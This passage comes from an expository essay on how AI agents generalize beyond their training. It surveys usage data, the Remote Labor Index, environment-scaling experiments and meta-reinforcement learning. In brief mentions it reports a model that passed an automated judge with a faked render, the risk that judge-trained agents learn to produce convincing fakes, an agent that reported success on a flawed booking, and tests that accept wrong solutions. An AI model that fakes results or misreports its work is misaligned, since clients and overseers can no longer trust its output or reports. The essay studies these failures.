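Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples, ten equally common classes, and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1/*k*. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. The best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

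The 15% error rate agrees with the Good-Turing estimate. If 17% of examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, about 17% of new photos will come from subpopulations the learner has never seen. It can only guess at those, and one guess in ten is right, so it gets about 15% of all new photos wrong. Memorization can't reduce this error because it only helps with subpopulations the learner has seen at least once.

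Feldman's argument supports premise 3 for agents only if they also meet his main assumption, that a learner can't work out the answer for a subpopulation without an example from it. This is plausible for the name of an unfamiliar bird, but much less so for an airline whose page explains how its auction works. Even within classification, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, finds it unclear how closely the settings used in such proofs resemble typical datasets.

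*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. A booking agent that had memorized one case with a split ticket and another with a pet in the cabin might then manage a booking with both. If so, rare training examples are useful for more than cases of the same kind.

The theory also implies that protecting privacy can make it harder for developers to learn from their users' rarer requests. The techniques for doing so limit how much any one example can influence the model, so they limit memorization, and accuracy can drop most for rare groups. Feldman cites an experiment in which training with such protection lowered accuracy at reading photographed house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can have a similar effect. A company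 that trains on private travel requests under strict protection may handle the common ones well but many of the rare ones poorly.

### How varied real use is

The Anthropic Economic Index provides the best public data on what people ask of these systems. In this series of reports, software sorts large samples of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by task, using categories from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation.

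Claude usage is heavily concentrated in common tasks but has a long tail of rarer ones. In data from August 2025, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that the least used 80% of task categories accounted for 12.7% of conversations on the Claude website and app. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the figure was 10.5%. Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations from November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of the total, and the most common, fixing software errors, made up 6%.

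This doesn't match the power law above, under which the ten most common kinds of task would make up 76%. Real use is spread much more evenly among the most common kinds, but frequency then drops enough that a few hundred categories cover most conversations. Developers who trained on those categories alone would miss perhaps one conversation in eight.

The next sample, from February 2026, gives some support to people who expect training to catch up with demand. Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19% of conversations, as more people brought questions about sports, shopping and home repairs. Yet almost all the tasks had already appeared in earlier samples, and new ones were becoming rarer. The missing mass therefore seemed small and shrinking, even as use grew more varied.

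Most of the weaknesses in that reading make the tail look smaller than it is. O*NET is a fixed list of tasks from existing occupations, so the software has to file a new kind of request under an old heading. One category can also cover very different tasks. "Fix errors in software" includes both a typo on a web page and a fault that appears once a month on one company's servers. To protect privacy, Anthropic removes groups with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts, and its finer clusters of requests must contain at least 500 conversations. The published figures therefore omit the kinds of request seen only once, which Good-Turing depends on.

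The tasks an agent receives also depend on what people choose to ask. The August report suggests that some tasks are rare because few people need them (its example is negotiating circus contracts), while others are rare because the model can't do them, the firm can't supply the necessary data or a regulator hasn't approved them. Logs don't include tasks that people have given up on or never tried. If agents improve, people will start requesting some of these tasks, and the tail may grow even as developers cover the tasks already in it.

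The mix of tasks also changes with the calendar. Anthropic (2026) switched from week-long samples to continuous ones and found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. A log from one week in May would give a poor estimate of how often an agent will encounter an obscure tax form in April.

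The same report describes a move from chat towards long sessions in which Claude works as an agent. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products, but in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a typical session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Unusual requests are riskier for an agent that works from one prompt, because the user doesn't correct its misunderstandings along the way as they can in a chat.

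### The Remote Labor Index

Usage data shows what people ask for, but testing an agent's range also requires checking the quality of its work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, made up of 240 projects in fields including architecture, game development, video, audio and data analysis. Almost all are jobs professionals had already done. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the finished human version. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars.

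The researchers began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They ruled out 21, for reasons such as a need for physical labour or results that take months to judge, and advertised for past work in each of the other 43. They also sought out unusual work. They took 33 projects from digital work they found online, and freelancers supplied a few more from outside Upwork's categories. After checking, the final set covers 23 of Upwork's categories.

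Three human evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results, missing pieces in 36%, and corrupt or empty files in nearly 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

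The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives it 41.3%. Three other recent models in the table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. An agent can now do about two-fifths of these projects as well as a paid professional, compared with one in forty for the best agent thirteen months earlier.

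In the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 results, the kind of work a project involved mattered more than how many steps it had. If a long job were simply many independent chances to meet an unseen kind of task and fail, success should fall steeply as jobs get longer. Instead, success was flat or rose slightly with the time a human had needed. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. In Anthropic's November 2025 data, success did fall as tasks got longer. However, Claude itself judged whether a conversation had succeeded, and a third of the conversations were about computing, where the Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder.

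The index leaves out much of what premise 2 describes. It has no tutoring or project management, because it excludes work that requires dealing with a client or a team. Its projects are fixed files, so nothing changes while the agent works, and nobody adapts to the agent. The researchers also advertised once per category instead of sampling jobs in proportion to demand, so 41.3% is only a rough guide to the share of freelance work that agents could take over.

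### Two explanations for a rising score

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% might mean that agents have become better at unfamiliar work. It might also mean that less of the work is unfamiliar to them. Let *m* be the share of test projects whose kind was absent from training, *s* the success rate on familiar kinds and *u* the success rate on unseen ones. Then

score = (1 − *m*) × *s* + *m* × *u*.

Two agents can get the same score on the index even though one of them would do very badly in a trade that neither developer had thought of. Suppose both agents complete half of the projects of kinds they were trained on. The first was trained on kinds that make up 80% of the index and completes only 5% of the rest, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41%. The second was trained on kinds that make up only 20% of the index but completes 39% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.39, or about 41%.

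Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, and none of the project descriptions can be found by searching the web, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. But because Upwork's categories are public, a developer could still commission thousands of other floor plans, ring designs and advertisements to train on. Such training would be legitimate and would make the agent more useful. It would raise the score by lowering *m* and might leave *u* unchanged.

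The harness also changed. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that inspects each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may therefore come from the new harness. The Center reports that the second agent improved results but does not say by how much.

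Wider coverage has a practical limit because someone has to score the practice work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched the human pass rate on four earlier models. On a newer model, GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of projects, while people passed 6.3%. One of that model's architectural renders looked good only because an image generator had made it, which a judge could discover only by opening the underlying 3D file. Developers who use a judge like this to train agents on new kinds of work may teach them to produce convincing fakes.

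Whether an agent generalized or had practised on floor plans makes no difference to a client who needs a floor plan today, but it matters a great deal for work that doesn't exist yet. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general cognitive skills much like a person's, and could take on new jobs as they arose. A calculator, by contrast, replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs they moved to next. Researchers can't tell from the score whether an agent has overfitted. To estimate *u* on its own, they have to know what the agent trained on and then test it on something they deliberately kept out, as in experiments with held-out environments.

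## Generalization from many training environments to unseen ones

A booking agent can encounter something new at three levels. A user may ask for another date on a familiar route, which is a new instance of a known task. A user may want a refund from an airline whose site the agent has only used for bookings, which is a new task in a known environment. Or the trip may involve a ferry company whose site follows rules the agent has never encountered, which is a new environment. An agent that can handle the new date and the refund may still fail on the ferry site.

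According to premise 3, a frozen policy does well only on what resembles its training. Researchers test this by holding something out of training, but what they hold out varies. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from unseen cases in environments the agent trained in. Results from held-out environments are less encouraging, and almost all of them come from small open models (2 to 27 billion weights).

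### Trajectory, task and environment scaling

Developers can enlarge an agent's training in three ways, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish by what each one adds:

- Trajectory scaling adds attempts. The agent books the same Oslo flight on the same site a thousand times, by different routes through the pages, and some attempts fail.
- Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting conditions under the same rules. The agent makes a thousand different bookings on that one site.
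- Environment scaling adds sets of rules. The agent books on a thousand sites that differ in what the buttons do, what the pages reveal or what feedback comes back.

Training an agent in a new environment also gives it new tasks and new attempts, but more tasks or attempts in the same environment don't expose it to how other environments work. For example, a thousand bookings on a site that offers bags before payment will never show the agent a bag option that comes after payment.

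A program can easily generate a thousand sites that differ only in code the agent never sees. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two environments by what an agent could notice:

*d*(*E*, *E*′) = sup_π *D*( *P*(*z*₁, …, *z*_H | π, *E*), *P*(*z*₁, …, *z*_H | π, *E*′) ).

Each *z* is one step's observation, action and returned signal, *H* is the number of steps, and *D* is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The distance between the two sites is the largest difference that any policy π in an agreed set can reveal by exploring both. If it is zero, the second site adds nothing to the training.

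Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that only environment scaling prepares an agent for unfamiliar rules, so evidence for the claim has to come from other work.

### XLand's changing curriculum

In 2021, before language models became the usual basis for agents, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world. A program generated the terrain and combined simple goals, such as standing near a purple cube or staying out of an opponent's sight, into a vast number of games. Each agent's network received its goal as part of its input.

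Training on a fixed distribution of these games worked less well than changing the distribution during training. Many random games are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, and the useful ones change as the agent improves. The developers therefore kept adjusting the distribution so that the agent mostly practised games at the edge of its ability. The agents trained this way scored in every held-out game that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

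This counts against a narrow reading of premise 3, since the agents handled games they had never played. But XLand was mostly what Zhang and colleagues call task scaling, because its controls and physics stayed the same and the held-out games combined the same kinds of goals and objects as the training games.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested language-model agents across environments that have much less in common. They used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) weights, each in one of five text environments, then tested it in all five. The table shows the change in score, out of 100, from before this training.

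| Training environment | 3B: gain there | 3B: average gain elsewhere | 7B: gain there | 7B: average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
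| BabyAI (moving objects around a grid) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively.

The agents handled new tasks in a known environment much better than they handled new environments. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how often the 7B model solved them before training. Training that model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it only slightly more, to 81.4.

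The average effects in unseen environments are small, but some individual effects are large, both positive and negative. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box, while the trained one had learned to search for the key details and pick them out of long results. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list.

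For training to transfer, a new environment therefore has to resemble the training environments in interface format as well as subject matter. Feedback also matters. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, and agents trained in other environments improved little there, perhaps because this reply doesn't help them correct themselves.

### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues then trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, in all 20 possible orders. The model usually kept most of what it had learned. When it trained in WebShop and then TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than after training there alone. Some pairs showed more forgetting than the "minimal" amount Xi and colleagues describe. The TextCraft score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA, and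 the ALFWorld score fell from 92.0 to 85.6 after training in BabyAI.

They also trained the model in all five environments, either in sequence or with the tasks mixed together, and the two methods gave comparable results. One network can evidently learn five quite different environments at once. The experiment didn't test generalization to unseen environments, though, because all five were used for training.

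The 20 pairs allow a small test of whether training in two environments prepares an agent for a third better than training in one. Averaged over all the pairs, scores in the remaining three environments rose by 3.8 points, hardly more than the 3.4 points from a single environment. Combining environments could also do harm. Training in ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7.

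The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from BabyAI's detailed feedback to SearchQA's strict rules works as a curriculum from easy to hard, much as in XLand.

Training an agent in two environments is not enough to establish how well it would generalize after training in two thousand. An agent may need dozens of environments before it stops relying on features specific to any one of them.

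### What makes an environment useful

Transfer is not always positive, even on average. Liu, Guan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory called SciWorld, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For the version of the model that they used in all four, all twelve transfers were negative. For example, training on ALFWorld's household chores cut success in SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%.

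This model's starting point probably explains part of the difference from Xi and colleagues' results. The original model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, so the team trained it on recorded attempts from three of the four environments before the reinforcement learning. It therefore already had abilities it could lose, and some of the decline is forgetting rather than a failure to generalize.

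Some training environments did less damage than others, and realism didn't explain which. Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved the agent's other abilities better than ALFWorld's realistic chores. The team found two properties that fit the ranking better:

- State richness is the amount of information the agent has to sift at each step. The team measured it by the average length of the description of the current state, which was 3,114 characters in Sokoban and 1,572 in ALFWorld.
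- Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. The team measured it by the average number of steps an attempt took, counting each failure as the maximum of 50. Sokoban averaged 44.0 steps and WebShop 33.9.

Sokoban and SciWorld scored fairly high on both measures and did the least damage. WebShop has rich pages but requires little planning, and ALFWorld's descriptions are short. With only four environments, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, and the team calls it indicative.

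An experiment on state richness supports that half of the claim. In about half of the training attempts, the team added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall was blue, without changing the task or its rules. After WebShop training with this text, the agent succeeded at 25.8% of household chores, compared with 17.0% after training without it and 21.9% before any WebShop training. The benefit was much smaller for agents trained in Sokoban or ALFWorld. Developers can easily add such text to almost any environment. For a booking agent, it might be advertisements and unrelated news on the airline's pages.

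The earlier training on recorded attempts helped the model retain its performance in the environments the recordings covered, but made it lose more in Sokoban, which they left out. When the model then trained in Sokoban, its success in WebShop fell by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% for a version that had skipped the recordings. After WebShop training, its success in Sokoban fell by 36%, while the other version improved slightly. A developer who doesn't know where an agent will work therefore can't choose the right recordings with confidence.

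### From ten environments to two thousand

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance's AI laboratory Seed, used far more training environments. A program collected real data from the web on thousands of themes, organized it into databases and wrote tools for working with them. After automatic tests, 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools remained.

Researchers trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, then tested them on four kinds of work from existing benchmarks: operating a database, searching the web, making a series of tool calls and serving airline customers. As the number of environments grew, the average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. It rose most steeply between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that.

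The 20-point gain overstates the effect of variety because the score at zero environments comes from the unmodified Qwen3-8B, whereas the trained model first learned to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger ByteDance model. The continued rise beyond ten environments is better evidence of that effect. Gains also varied within a single benchmark, where success at operating a database roughly quadrupled but success at controlling a web browser stayed at 4.0%.

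Like XLand's developers, Dong and colleagues adapted the training to the agent's weaknesses. A second program examined where the agent failed and generated new tasks to target those failures. Two rounds of this raised a larger model's success rate at database work from 29.5% to 38.1%.

### How fast each kind of scaling pays off

More environments usually come with more tasks and more attempts, so a rising curve doesn't show which of them is responsible. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated them by increasing one at a time, up to 32-fold, while keeping the other two fixed. They worked with open models of 4 to 14 billion weights. Their measure of failure is *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the success rate on held-out tests, and they fitted it with

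*L* = *L*_∞ + *K* *D*^−α.

Here *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task, and *L*_∞ is the failure that remains however large *D* becomes. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest shrinks. These are the results for an 8B model on mathematics and coding:

| What grows | α | Growth needed to halve the reducible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 times |
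| Attempts per task | 0.11 | about 550 times |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and kind of work that He and colleagues tried. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped. Two training runs that used the same amount of computing but divided it differently among environments, tasks and attempts ended up 14 percentage points apart.

Whether this result favors environment scaling depends on what counts as an environment. In the mathematics and coding tests, all the environments were variants of one Python tool, for example one that remembers earlier commands and one that doesn't. For agents that repair software, use apps or browse the web, He and colleagues could separate two kinds of change. A new "world" is a different code repository, app or site with its own contents. A new "structure" changes the tools, rules or checks inside the same world.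 The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds and 0.28 for new structures, the latter about the same as for new tasks.

One software repair experiment kept the number of training environments at 64 and varied only how many repositories they came from. An agent trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of problems in unseen repositories, while an agent trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%.

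Repositories, apps and sites with their own contents helped most, while changing the rules of a familiar environment helped no more than adding tasks did. This is slightly at odds with the view of Zhang and colleagues that rule changes are central to environment scaling. Their classification would arguably treat a new repository operated with the same commands as new tasks in an old environment. The results suggest that developers of a booking agent might do better to collect many real travel sites than to rearrange the steps of one.

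### When more environments don't help

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, assembled 200 environments for agents that work from images and trained open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on increasing numbers of them. Performance fluctuated and sometimes fell as the number of environments grew, instead of improving steadily.

They then selected 30 of the 200, favouring environments that require abilities not yet covered and avoiding near-duplicates and conflicts. To detect a conflict, they compared the directions *g*₁ and *g*₂ in which training on each of two environments would move the model's weights. If the cosine of the angle between them is negative, a step that improves the agent in one environment tends to make it worse in the other.

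In unseen environments that need a single response, the smaller model's success rate was 13.8% before training. It reached 17.6% after training on all 200 environments, 17.9% after 30 random ones and 21.0% after the 30 selected ones. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left out the check for conflicts.

These results don't show that breadth itself does harm. Zhu and colleagues kept total compute fixed, so with 200 environments each one received about a seventh of the practice it would have had with 30. They acknowledge that the agent may not have been fully trained on some of them. Conflict between environments also seems worse with images. One model trained on a mixture of environments did 10.7% worse than separate models trained on each, but only 1.3% worse when they replaced the pictures with text descriptions.

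A simpler reason why a larger collection can be worse is that some of its environments are faulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined an open collection of about 15,000 environments for agents that work by typing commands. More than 60% had at least one defect, such as a test that accepts wrong solutions. Yao, Pang and colleagues removed the defective environments, along with any that a much stronger model failed twice, and kept about 3,500. Models with 2 to 27 billion weights improved more when trained on this smaller set than on the full one. On average, the gain from reinforcement learning was 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

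### The idea that training recombines existing skills

Yao and colleagues propose an explanation for how an agent trained on a quarter of the environments could improve at unfamiliar work. They suggest that the agent gets its skills, such as searching files or installing a package, mostly from pretraining and from imitating recorded attempts, and that reinforcement learning adds few new ones. In their account, reinforcement learning shapes broader behaviours, such as looking around before acting or giving up on an approach that keeps failing, and these determine which skills the agent uses and when. The agent generalizes when these behaviours combine its existing skills in a way that suits the new task.

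One study looked for 60 skills in an 8B model's attempts at 589 test tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that tended to appear together before training still did afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two patterns. The pattern of which tasks the model used similar skills on changed much more, with a correlation of 0.27, though some of that change could be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same task.

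The researchers also tried to predict from a record of each attempt whether it had succeeded. They scored the predictions by the probability that a random success ranked above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based on a list of the skills that appeared scored about 0.55. Those based on twelve measures of behaviour scored 0.64 before reinforcement learning and 0.74 after.

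Two training experiments are more persuasive because they vary the range of training and measure the effect. In one, researchers first trained two models on about 13,600 recorded attempts each, covering a narrow range of skills for one model and a wide range for the other. The models performed about equally well at first, but after the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on the wider range was clearly ahead. In the other experiment, they cut reinforcement learning from eight kinds of work to four, with no significant loss even on the four left out. Training on only two, debugging and system administration, lowered the overall result, but it remained well above the level before reinforcement learning.

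The hypothesis also fits the agent that shopped more effectively after training in SearchQA. It could already type a query, and the training taught it to choose better ones. But behaviours that accompany success don't always cause it. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often. When Yao and colleagues rewarded checking, the agents checked more but did no better overall, though penalizing repetitive loops did help.

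If the hypothesis is right, premise 3 needs a more generous reading. An agent can manage a ferry site that looks nothing like the sites it trained on if it can already read timetables and fill in forms, and has learned to confirm a result before reporting it. It may fail at tasks that need a skill it never acquired, since reinforcement learning on other sites would be unlikely to teach it that skill.

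### Agents that stop attending to the task

Training can also strengthen habits that transfer badly. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from the middle of real attempts in ALFWorld, WebShop and a science laboratory, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They told the models they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 95% in WebShop and 37% in the laboratory.

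The models acted most readily when the next step seemed obvious. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses in such cases, compared with 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. A booking agent with this tendency might find a flight in the basket and pay for it without checking the destination.

This doesn't show where the habit comes from, so the team also followed seven open models as the models learned to imitate recorded attempts. As training went on, the models generally gave less weight to the words of the task and more to the current observation. The team then changed only the task, so that the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models became more likely to take that action anyway. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

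The likely reason is that a model can predict a recorded action in two ways. If the shopper in the recordings always buys after selecting a size and a colour, the model can learn to buy at that point without comparing the product with the request. Both methods fit the recordings equally well and give different results only when the task changes.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from a single model, Qwen3-4B, which also became less sensitive to the task. The problem persisted in an 8B model trained on a mixture of all three environments, so variety didn't fix it either, at least on a small scale.

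A change to the training objective was more successful. For each recorded response, the team compared how badly the model predicted it under a wrong task and under the right one:

ρ = (prediction error under a similar but wrong task) / (prediction error under the right task).

A model that ignores the task makes the same error in both cases, so its ρ is 1. Adding a penalty whenever ρ fell below its value at the start of training raised Qwen3-8B's average success on tests outside its training conditions from 42.5% to 47.6%. Adding environments alone might not have had this effect, because a model can learn to follow obvious cues in each one.

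### Whether broad enough training would suffice

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, compares the current state of reinforcement learning to that of language models before GPT-3. Until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually took a pretrained model and trained it further for each task, and the result did poorly on anything else. GPT-3 was trained on far more text and could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input. Mechanize argues that developers now train agents in a narrow set of environments and get narrow abilities, and that training across a vast number of environments would produce agents that adapt quickly to new ones. On this view, results like those of Xi and colleagues are to be expected until the scale increases.

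The power law found by He and colleagues lends this some support. With an exponent of 0.44, cutting the reducible failure to a tenth would take about 190 times as many worlds. Their largest set of software environments covered 11 repositories, so this would mean roughly 2,000, which a large developer could easily manage. Adding only new tasks, with an exponent of 0.26, would take about 7,000 times as many tasks for the same reduction. The exponents for environments were also slightly higher in larger models, but the differences are within the margin of error. However, a factor of 190 is far beyond the range that He and colleagues measured, and even if the law held, the irreducible failure *L*_∞ would remain.

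The comparison with GPT-3 is weakest on the supply of training material. People had already written the text that GPT-3 trained on, and each prediction could be checked against the next word. An environment needs working rules and a reliable test of success, and someone has to build both, though programs can now do much of this work. He et al. put the cost of one generated environment at about four dollars, and found that generated environments kept helping until they outnumbered real ones by roughly nine to one. The defects that Yao et al. found show what can happen when nobody checks the environments.

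It is also unclear what GPT-3's success demonstrated. Its training text was so broad that much of what people later asked for resembled something in it. As with the rising scores on the Remote Labor Index, breadth may have reduced the share of unfamiliar tasks more than it raised the success rate on them. Training agents on a similar scale could be just as commercially valuable and still leave premise 3 true.

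The most relevant evidence would come from the leading laboratories, which can train large models across many environments, but Yao and colleagues note that these developers disclose little about how they design such training. ByteDance Seed is a partial exception because it took part in *Agent-World*, but the models in that study were small. The larger one, with 14 billion weights, averaged 13.3% on a benchmark of work with real software services, compared with 54.7% for ByteDance's own Seed 2.0. Small models may have too few skills to recombine, so these experiments may understate what broad training can do.

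If a ferry company sells tickets in a way that no training site did, even a very broadly trained agent would have to work out the new rules from the company's web pages while trying to book.

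## Working out an unfamiliar environment while acting in it

An agent with frozen weights can still learn to navigate the ferry company's site through in-context adaptation. The weights θ fix a function, π_θ(*a* | *h*), that gives the probability of each action *a* given the history *h* of what the agent has observed and done. This function stays the same after release, but *h* grows as the agent works, so what it has seen on the site can change what it does next.

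Any network that reads its history can change its behaviour like this. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the training rewarded.

### An objective that rewards finding out

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy to adapt. The developers draw an environment *E* from a distribution *p*(*E*), let the policy act in it for *H* steps, and adjust the weights to maximize the expected return

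𝔼[ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_H ], with *E* ~ *p*(*E*) and *a*ₜ ~ π_θ(*a* | *h*ₜ).

The average is over both environments and the chance events within each one. The policy receives its own history *h*ₜ but not the identity of its environment.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) divides the *H* steps into trials, which are repeated attempts at the same task. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory until a new task begins, so it can use what it learned in one trial during the next.

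Suppose a familiar menu on a travel site always leads to a fare worth 5 points, while an unfamiliar one leads to a fare worth 8 points on half of all sites and to nothing on the rest. With a single trial, the familiar menu is better, since the unfamiliar one is worth only 4 points on average. With five trials, an agent that always uses the familiar menu collects 25 points. An agent that tries the unfamiliar menu first, and switches to the familiar one if it finds nothing, collects 40 points on half of the sites and 20 on the others, or 30 on average. Training therefore makes the exploratory first click more likely, even though that click yields one point less on average than the familiar menu. Once the agent knows what the unfamiliar menu does, exploring further adds no points, so the agent also learns to stop exploring.

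If its memory cleared after every trial, the agent would face the same choice between 5 and 4 points each time and would never explore.

Training language-model agents with reinforcement learning on long tasks has much the same form as meta-learning, though few developers call it that. The model reads its own earlier steps, and a score at the end rewards the steps that led to success, including those that only gathered information.

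### A visible page with hidden rules

A booking page may show an agent everything it needs if the agent already knows how the site works, but on a new site the page doesn't show which rules apply. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this problem arises whenever a policy trains in a limited number of conditions and then has to act in others. Even if every state is fully visible, the agent's uncertainty about its environment turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of acting when part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP because it arises from the agent's lack of knowledge.

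An agent can take further steps, and what it should do next depends on which possibilities remain. Classification doesn't have this difficulty. A program that names the bird in a photo gets one guess, so it should give the most likely name, however unsure it is.

Suppose a form's "save" control has a 70% chance of being in one place and a 10% chance of being in each of three others. A wrong click does no harm, and the page shows whether the form has been saved. A policy that always clicks the most likely place succeeds on the first click on 70% of sites and fails on the other 30%, no matter how many times it tries.

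A policy that remembers its failures rules out the first place after one bad click. The other three had 10% each and now have a third each. It tries them in turn, so the average number of clicks is

0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6.

A policy without memory could also choose at random every time. If it clicks place *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, it takes 1/*q*ᵢ clicks on average to find the control when it is there. The overall average is lowest when each *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of the probability that the control is at place *i*, which gives (√0.7 + 3√0.1)² ≈ 3.2 clicks.

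| Policy | Sites where it eventually saves | Average clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its best guess | 70% | 1 where it succeeds, endless elsewhere |
| Chooses at random, without memory | 100% | 3.2 |
| Rules out what has failed | 100% | 1.6 |

Ordinary training can easily produce the first policy. An agent that practises on 50 sites can learn to recognize each one and remember where its "save" control is. Its first guess in training is then always right, so it never learns what to do when that guess fails. If it trains on far more sites than it can memorize, it starts to benefit from searching. This is a reason to use many training environments, even if none of them resembles the ferry company's.

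Ghosh and colleagues also tested a method for cases with few training conditions. It uses an ensemble, a group of policies whose disagreements indicate what training left uncertain. The ensemble generalized significantly better than existing methods on Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated video games.

The example depends on the agent noticing that a click has failed. The booking agent that bought a fare without a bag and reported success didn't notice its mistake, so it had no reason to look for a cause.

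### When adapting requires a causal model

An agent that finds the "save" control by elimination needs to know very little about the site, but adapting to a shift can require much more knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, for a large class of cases, an agent that adapts well enough must have learned a causal model. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, and so what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Researchers already knew the converse, that a good causal model is enough for finding a good policy after a shift.

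They define a shift σ as an intervention on the process that generates the data, such as a change in how often some condition occurs. The agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy under that shift:

regret(σ) = (expected utility of the best policy under σ) − (expected utility of the agent's policy under σ).

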